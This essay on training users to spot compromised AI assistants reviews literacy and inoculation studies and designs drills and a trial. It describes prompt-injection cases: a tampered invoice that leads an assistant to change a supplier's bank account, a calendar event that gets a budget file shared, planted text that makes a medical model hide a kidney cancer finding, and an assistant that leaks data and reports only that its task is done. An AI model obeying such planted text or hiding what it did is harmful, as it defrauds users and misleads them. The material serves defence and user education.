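Two online games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, teach people about misinformation by having them produce it. Several studies reported that players rated fake news as less reliable after playing than before. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five of these studies to check whether players had become better at telling fake news from true news.

Participants had rated each item on a scale, so the researchers could treat every point on the scale as a possible threshold for calling an item fake. Each threshold gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and plotting these pairs produces a curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who separates fake items from real ones perfectly. Like d′, the area is meant to measure skill separately from suspicion, but it doesn't require two bell curves of equal width.

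*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* reports that, where the true and fake items were comparable, players became more likely to call any item false, including true ones. The original researchers had taken the lower ratings for fake news as a sign of success. If most of the news that people read is true, the added suspicion could lead them to dismiss more true stories than false ones.

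The teaching method may be fixable. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) found that players of inoculation games got better at telling true news from fake when the researchers added exercises with feedback. The German phishing tutorial, which also raised sensitivity, had people commit to an answer and then explained the right one. Feedback on individual cases therefore looks promising, though neither result shows that it would work with AI assistants.

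### Lessons about AI

Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short lesson about ChatGPT on pupils in their last year of high school. A randomly chosen group read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the pupils then solved mathematical puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Overall, they adopted 52.1 per cent of the wrong recommendations.

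The lesson did not significantly reduce this share, and the pupils who had read it ignored more of the correct recommendations. In signal detection terms, false alarms rose without a clear increase in hits. The title, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, covers only the first finding. The second is at least as important, because it means the lesson may have left pupils worse at using ChatGPT than no lesson at all. A longer course with practice might do better, but greater caution among its pupils would not be enough to show that it had worked.

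An earlier experiment had more success with some people. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, Chiang and Yin (2022) gave people different tutorials before they made decisions with a model's help. Some cases were unlike those the model had learned from, and its advice on them was less dependable. An interactive tutorial about that model reduced reliance on it in these cases, but only among people who were fairly good at the task themselves. No tutorial changed how much weaker performers relied on the model.

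Skill at the task also seemed to help the programmers who checked an agent's code. The bookkeeper can learn from a course on AI that her assistant sometimes invents figures, but she still needs to know the accounts or have a record to compare with to tell that a particular figure is wrong.

The experiments with AI-trained doctors and with programmers who received feedback can't show whether such training works, because neither had a comparison group without the training.

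### A promise to be careful

Li and colleagues make the strongest claim for training against compromised assistants. At the end of their experiment, they asked participants whether they would be more cautious with AI in future. Over 90 per cent of those who had noticed an attack when shown the persistent reminder or the interrupting alert said yes. Li and colleagues conclude that simulated attacks are an effective way to educate users, and propose their platform as a "security flight simulator" where people can safely learn from failure.

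The figure measures what participants intended to do, and the experiment did not check whether they did it. Few participants were likely to say they would be less careful next time, because they had just learned that the assistant had been working against them. In the phishing research, people's knowledge and attitudes improved far more than their behaviour did. Greater caution would not necessarily be an improvement either, since the high school pupils also became more cautious about ChatGPT's correct answers.

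The figure also comes from a small and unusual group. Of the 85 participants who noticed something at least once, between 16 and 47 must have been in the group with the static notice, which leaves 38 to 69 who got one of the two stronger warnings. People who noticed attacks tended to be warier of AI from the start, so some of them would probably have been careful in future without the experiment.

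The paper's introduction applies the 90 per cent figure to "deceived" users, but the detailed result is for people who noticed that something was wrong. Training is supposed to teach the people who are fooled, yet the much larger group who noticed nothing were less likely to say that they would be more cautious.

Simulated attacks may still be a good way to teach, as the spacecraft experiment suggests. Researchers could test this on Li and colleagues' platform by giving half of a group practice with attacks and feedback, and the other half ordinary tasks. Some months later, they could test everyone on new attacks mixed with clean tasks, without telling them it was a test.

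## What an AI street smarts course would contain

No trial has tested a complete course, so anyone designing one has to assemble it from separate lessons. In the table, "tested" means researchers have tried the lesson on people using AI, and "borrowed" means the evidence for it comes from another field. "Untested" means the idea is reasonable but no trial has shown that teaching it works.

| Part of the course | Status | Support |
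|---|---|---|
| How language models work and fail | Tested, with mixed results | A short text did not help pupils reject wrong answers; a game made people harder to persuade |
| Narrowing the assistant's access before a task | Untested | Limits reduce what an attack can do, but lessons may not get users to set them |
| Watching for departures from the request | Untested | Alerts beside suspicious output helped, but users may not learn to manage without them |
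| Making one independent check | Borrowed | Advice on payment fraud; experiments with pilots and drone operators |
| Stopping, keeping the record and reporting | Borrowed | Experience with recovering stolen payments |
| Practising on mixed cases with feedback | Borrowed | Experiments on phishing, fake news and automation |
| Repeating the practice after some months | Borrowed | A phishing tutorial |

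*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) presents a game in which people without technical training play the part of a language model and go through the main stages of its training. Playing it reduced an AI's success at persuading people in three realistic scenarios. The paper leaves open how long this effect lasts and whether players can tell malicious persuasion from well-meant persuasion. They may have become more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart, like the pupils who rejected more of ChatGPT's correct answers.

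### The defences people already have

A course should concentrate on what people lack. In their January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe three layers of human defence against con artists. Instinct helps people judge tone and motive from little information, and makes them careful about anything that could do serious harm or can't be undone. Social learning helps them decide whom to trust, because they remember who has helped and who has cheated. Training for the situation gives them procedures, approvals and someone to ask. People also have what Schneier and Raghavan call an interruption reflex, which makes them pause when something feels wrong.

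Only part of the first layer works with an AI assistant. The bookkeeper's caution about irreversible steps still helps if she knows the assistant is about to take one. Her ear for tone helps little because a compromised assistant can write as politely as before. The interruption reflex needs a trigger, and in Li and colleagues' mail task the assistant had deleted the evidence.

Users have even less of the second layer. People learn whom to distrust by finding out who cheated them, but a bookkeeper whose AI assistant leaks her inbox may never find out. She would then have no warning to pass on to her colleagues, and would mostly tell them about the hours it saved her.

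A course can build on rules that people already follow, because procedures carry over best to AI assistants. If a firm requires staff to phone any supplier that changes banks, the rule works equally well whether the news comes from a letter, a caller or an AI assistant.

Schneier and Raghavan also give an example of the first two layers failing. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man claiming to be a police officer phoned fast-food restaurants and, over long calls, persuaded managers to strip-search employees. The managers had ordinary instincts and knew ordinary norms, but the caller controlled what they heard. They could have tested his claim by hanging up and calling the police station. A user whose assistant supplies both a claim and the evidence for it is in a similar position.

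### Before the assistant starts

Before connecting an assistant to anything, users should ask who could have written what it will read, what it can reach, and which of its actions they could not undo. Anyone with the bookkeeper's address could have written the emails in her inbox. The assistant may be able to reach her mail, the supplier list and the firm's bank. She could not take back a sent message or, in many cases, a payment.

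She can use these answers to decide which settings to change, where the product allows it. She can let the assistant read mail but not send or delete it, and draft payments but not release them. It doesn't need the supplier list to write a summary. Changing the settings takes a few minutes when she sets up the job, whereas close reading takes time on every task.

She should use settings for this, because an assistant may not follow a written instruction. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested an assistant that could send email but was told to do so only when appropriate, for example when the user had authorised it. When the user had delegated little authority, a version built on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, still sent the email 54.0 per cent of the time if the incoming message claimed authority and 49.8 per cent if it did not. Newer models may well do better,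 but an assistant without access to a send function cannot send email.

The course should also teach people to name the action they want ("draft a reply that accepts the meeting") rather than let whoever wrote the document choose it. *SIEVE* (2025) describes a program that screens an assistant's actions for prompt injection, and one of the attacks it missed. A user asked the assistant to follow the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". The event's description contained an attacker's instruction to share a budget file with an outsider and give him permission to edit it. The program approved this because the user had told the assistant to do what the event said. Without a trusted copy of the original, even the user might have been unable to tell that the instruction was false.

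Existing guides for the public cover ordinary AI mistakes rather than manipulation. Gradient Institute's *The Everyday Guide to Using AI Safely* suggests asking whether accuracy matters and whether the output is easy to check, and says AI is probably fine to use if both answers are yes. That is a good rule for mistakes, but a manipulated assistant can write a correct summary and still leak data, so the bookkeeper also has to ask what the assistant can access.

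### While it works and when it has finished

The user knows what she asked for, so she should compare the assistant's actions with her request rather than with a general idea of what looks suspicious. She should question any recipient she did not mention, any changed payment details and any step that her request does not explain. She can check for these when the product asks for approval or lists what it has done, so she doesn't have to watch continuously, which people do badly.

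Users also have to learn that a manipulated answer may show little sign of manipulation. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), researchers planted instructions that made a medical model reassure the reader and leave out signs of disease. In one case, the model turned a report of kidney cancer into a general message that all was well. A judge that had not seen the input spotted the manipulation in only 2 of 50 answers. When the judge instead received a verbal description of the model's internal state, it spotted 49 of 50, with almost no false alarms on clean cases. Ordinary users have no such description, so they have to read the source themselves.

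After the task, one well-chosen check is more useful than several poor ones, and the user should put more effort into it when the stakes are higher. For a meeting time, opening the original email may be enough. For a flight, she can look up the fare on the airline's own site. For a payment to a new account, she should make a phone call. Before relying on any source, she should ask whether someone who misled the assistant could also have altered that source.

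### An invoice in two versions

Security specialists already use the invoice as an example. OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance, has listed the main risks of AI agents (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, 2025). Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* describes one of OWASP's scenarios, in which a poisoned invoice leads a finance assistant to recommend an urgent payment to an attacker's account.

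The exercise below gives the bookkeeper practice at this. In the tampered version, an attacker has got into the mail system of her supplier, Hartley Paper, and added hidden text to a genuine email.

| | Clean version | Tampered version |
|---|---|---|
| Her request | Prepare the payment for Hartley's May invoice and leave it for approval | The same |
| What the email shows her | An invoice for $4,860, payable to the usual account, and a note that Priya has replaced Tom in accounts | The same |
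| What else the assistant reads | Nothing | Hidden text with a new account number and a claim that someone has confirmed it by phone |
| The payment it prepares | $4,860 to the account ending 4417 | $4,860 to the account ending 9026 |
| Its comment | The invoice matches the order | The invoice matches the order, and the new bank details are confirmed |
| Supplier list afterwards | Account ending 4417 | Account ending 9026, because the assistant has updated the list |
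| Last month's bank statement | Account ending 4417 | Account ending 4417 |
| Best response | Approve the payment | Hold the payment and ring Hartley on the number in the paper file |

The change from Tom to Priya is harmless and appears in both versions. A trainee who holds the payment in the clean version because of it has raised a false alarm. In the tampered version, the supplier list matches the payment only because the assistant changed both. A reply to the email might reach the attacker. The bank statement shows that the account has changed, but not whether Hartley changed it.

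The exercise therefore needs a third version, in which Hartley really has moved to another bank and says so openly in the email. The prepared payment looks the same as in the tampered version, and only the call can show whether it is genuine. The right response is to ring, confirm the new account number and pay. Someone who still refuses to pay after the call has learned to be suspicious without learning to judge when a payment is safe.

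Many trainees will want to ask the assistant whether the new account is right. Bayes' rule, which shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, explains why this is nearly worthless:

new odds = old odds × P(answer if the account is false) ÷ P(answer if it is genuine)

Suppose the bookkeeper thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the account is false (odds of 0.111). The assistant would confirm a genuine account perhaps 98 times in 100. It might confirm a false one 95 times in 100, because it has read only the planted claim. Its confirmation changes the odds to 0.111 × 0.95 ÷ 0.98 = 0.108, which lowers the chance that the account is false from 10 to 9.7 per cent.

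Hartley's accounts department might confirm a genuine account number 99 times in 100 and mistakenly confirm a false one, by misreading it, once in 100. If it confirms the number, the chance of fraud falls to about 0.1 per cent. If it denies the number, the chance rises to about 92 per cent. All these probabilities are illustrative, but the difference between the two checks would remain even if the probabilities changed a lot.

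There is a little direct evidence about what assistants report after an attack. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), only one attack on a frontier model succeeded. The assistant sent out the data and reported only that it had completed the user's task. One case can't establish a rate, but it shows that even a model that resists most attacks can fail to report one that succeeds.

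Asking a model directly whether a text contains hidden instructions can help more. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that some models recognise planted instructions when asked to look for them, yet follow the same instructions while doing a task. The bookkeeper might therefore spot an attack by giving the email to a separate assistant and asking it to check. But the highest-scoring model that worked from such a request alone wrongly flagged about 14 to 15 per cent of clean pages. If one page in 1,000 contained an attack, fewer than one in 130 of its warnings would be right.

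The advice to phone comes from experience with business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a supplier or colleague and redirect a payment. An FBI brochure puts reported losses at $3 billion in 2025. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) recommends confirming any change of account details through a second channel. An older FBI page, also called *Business Email Compromise*, tells people to look up the company's number themselves instead of using the one in the message. J.P. Morgan recommends using contact details the customer already has, and warns that criminals create fake websites and search results. J.P. Morgan's rule is better for someone with an AI assistant, who may well look up a number by asking the assistant. She should also ask Hartley to read out its account number, since a busy clerk may simply say yes to the one she reads.

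### When the check fails

Users should check when they notice an odd detail, and move to the full response if the check fails. If the bookkeeper shut down her assistant at every oddity, nearly all the shutdowns would be unnecessary.

Once Hartley has said that the account isn't theirs, she should stop the task and remove the assistant's access in the settings of her mail and accounting programs, because telling the assistant to stop works only if the assistant obeys. She should then save the conversation, the list of actions and any new entries in the assistant's memory. She should also keep the email, because investigators will need it. The FBI also advises victims to keep original records and any account numbers, addresses and phone numbers that the criminals used. Finally, she should tell whoever handles security, who can look for other changes and warn colleagues.

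If the money has already gone, the first step is to contact the bank, which the FBI tells victims to ask immediately for a recall. According to the *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the FBI's recovery team opened 3,900 cases in 2025, covering attempted thefts of $1.16 billion, and froze $679 million, or 58 per cent. These cases include many kinds of fraud, and the report doesn't show how recovery depended on delay, so the figure can't show how much acting an hour sooner helps. Still, a recall can work only while the money is in an account that a bank can freeze. In one case, an entire $449,000 house payment was still in such an account. In a fictional example from U.S. Bank, a company finds the fraud after the money has left the receiving account.

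A report can also protect strangers. In March 2025 an elderly person in Missouri reported a fraudulent transfer, and the FBI had the receiving account frozen. In April a city office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier report, the receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the sending bank recalled it. A firm with only one bookkeeper can benefit from other firms' reports in the same way.

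### Drills

Practice has to include both clean and tampered cases, or trainees will learn that the right answer is always to object. The cases also have to match, or trainees may learn to rely on differences unrelated to the attack. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) shows that in the usual tests, a software detector could score 0.91 to 0.98 (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) from simple statistics about the conversation, mostly the position of the text it was classifying. The paper's remedy is to add "clean twins", which are the same moments without the attack, and harmless "look-alikes" in the attack's formatting.

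People could learn the same kind of shortcut. If every tampered invoice in the drills is urgent, trainees will learn to distrust urgency. The two invoices above are a matched pair, and the supplier who really changed banks is a legitimate case that resembles an attack. *BrowseSafe++* could supply material for other drills, since it contains 38,675 pairs of attacked and clean web pages, most built from injections found on real sites. Course designers would still have to run an assistant on each pair and show trainees what a user would see.

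Trainees should get feedback after each decision, while they still remember their reasons. It should show what a good check would have revealed and how many minutes they spent on any needless call. Tampered cases have to be far more common in the drills than in real life, because at a rate of one in a thousand, an hour of drills would probably contain none. Trainees should be told that the real rate is much lower.

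Some drills should use attacks that the trainee can't detect. In one, the assistant summarizes her inbox perfectly but also leaks its contents unless she has already removed its permission to send messages. The only fair way to score this drill is to check her settings, and it teaches her that she has to protect herself from some attacks in advance.

The course should also save entire types of attack for later, so that someone who has practised on false invoices might next meet a planted memory or an altered hotel comparison. Real attackers change their methods too. In *BrowseSafe++*, a program revised failed attacks after seeing how the assistant responded, and the revised attacks succeeded 79 per cent of the time on average. Repeating the course every four to six months is a reasonable first guess, because the German phishing tutorial lost about half of its effect in four months, but it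 is unknown how fast people forget lessons about AI assistants.

### A trial of the course

A fair trial would randomly assign people to the course or to an equally long lesson on getting more out of an AI assistant. Some months later, both groups would do ten ordinary office tasks with an assistant. During one task, chosen at random, the assistant would be tampered with in a way the course had not covered. Participants would have agreed to a study that might involve deception, but would not know that these tasks were a security test.

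Researchers should score whether people notice manipulation separately from how they act. *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment on manipulative chatbots, recorded both whether people flagged a suspicious message and whether they went along with what the AI was steering them towards. The trial would record hits, false alarms, the time taken and the money lost, preferably from a real bonus.

Suppose the course raises the share of attacks that people notice from 9 to 20 per cent, the gap between the static notice and the persistent reminder in Li and colleagues' experiment. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (the power) and accept a 5 per cent risk of finding one by chance. The values 0.84 and 1.96 from the normal curve correspond to these choices. With one tampered task per person, the number of people needed in each group is

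n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 × 0.91 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 − 0.09)² ≈ 157.

A slightly more exact formula gives 160 per group. If a quarter of participants drop out before the later test, the researchers have to recruit about 214 per group.

A rise in detection from 9 to 20 per cent would not be enough to show that the course worked, because trained users might simply have become more suspicious of every task. If the untrained group wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean tasks, its sensitivity (d′) is about 0.3. A trained group with the same sensitivity would also reach 20 per cent if it flagged between 12 and 13 per cent of clean tasks. With one clean task each, 160 people per group would be too few to detect that increase in false alarms reliably. Nine clean tasks each should be ample, even though one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

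Losses are harder to measure than noticing. If only half of the people who notice an attack also stop it, training would raise the share of attacks stopped from 4.5 to 10 per cent, and detecting that difference takes about 350 people per group. A trial with 160 per group could show that trained people notice more attacks but not whether they lose less.

### Who should carry the burden

Li and colleagues call the user the "last line of defense". They argue that assistants work in open environments where no technical safeguard is fully reliable, so some attacks will get past the software and reach a person. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attacks succeeded between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Even at 0.5 per cent, an attacker who made a hundred independent attempts would have a 39 per cent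 chance of succeeding at least once.

One objection to training is that it shifts blame from the companies that make assistants to the people who use them. The company decides whether an assistant can send mail by default and whether an approval request shows a changed account number. The user may see only an approval button, but the record will show that she approved the request. If she has taken a course, her employer can also say she should have known better. Schneier and Raghavan call an AI system's lack of an interruption reflex an engineering deficiency. They would have a drive-through restaurant's assistant handle food orders and pass everything else to a manager.

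OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It compares an assistant to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so a separate system caps the refunds. OpenAI wants assistants to have similar limits, so that a successful manipulation does little damage.

The best argument for training users is that an assistant's maker can't know what each user intends. A payment to a new account is routine for a firm that has just hired a builder but alarming for one that hasn't. If the software blocks both, people will switch it off. Limiting the assistant's access also does nothing about biased advice, because the user takes the harmful step herself, for example by buying the wrong insurance. Users also need some protection now, whatever makers do later.

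Those who blame the makers can answer that being the last person able to stop an attack doesn't make a user good at spotting one. Most of Li and colleagues' participants missed every attack, and no training can help users spot a leak that leaves no trace they can see. A company that can count on users to take the blame also has less reason to fix its product. I find this argument stronger than the case for training when it comes to leaks and unwanted actions, but weaker when it comes to advice.

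We lack reliable figures for the cost of either approach, but the bookkeeper's numbers allow a rough comparison. Suppose the course and its repeats take her three hours a year, worth $90, and she has a 2 per cent chance each year of meeting a planted payment that would cost $20,000. That is an average loss of $400 a year. If the course raises the share of attacks she stops from 4.5 to 10 per cent, it saves $22 a year. Her yearly risk would have to be about 8 per cent for the course to pay for itself from payment fraud alone.

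The same $90 could instead go towards a safer default, in which the assistant can't edit saved bank details and the accounting program holds any payment to a new account until she has phoned the supplier. Ten calls a year cost $25, which leaves $65, or 130 minutes, for the other delays the restrictions cause. This default would match the course if it stopped 10 per cent of planted payments, and would pay for itself at 27 per cent. At 80 per cent, it would save about $300.

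The 80 per cent is a guess, and the comparison favours the default because it includes only the kind of loss the default targets. The course might also help her with travel fares, job applicants and insurance. The default works only if she rings a number that the attacker didn't supply, but she could learn to do that in ten minutes. A third group in the trial, with safer defaults and only that short lesson, would show how much the rest of the course adds, provided the researchers also measured how much time the defaults take up.
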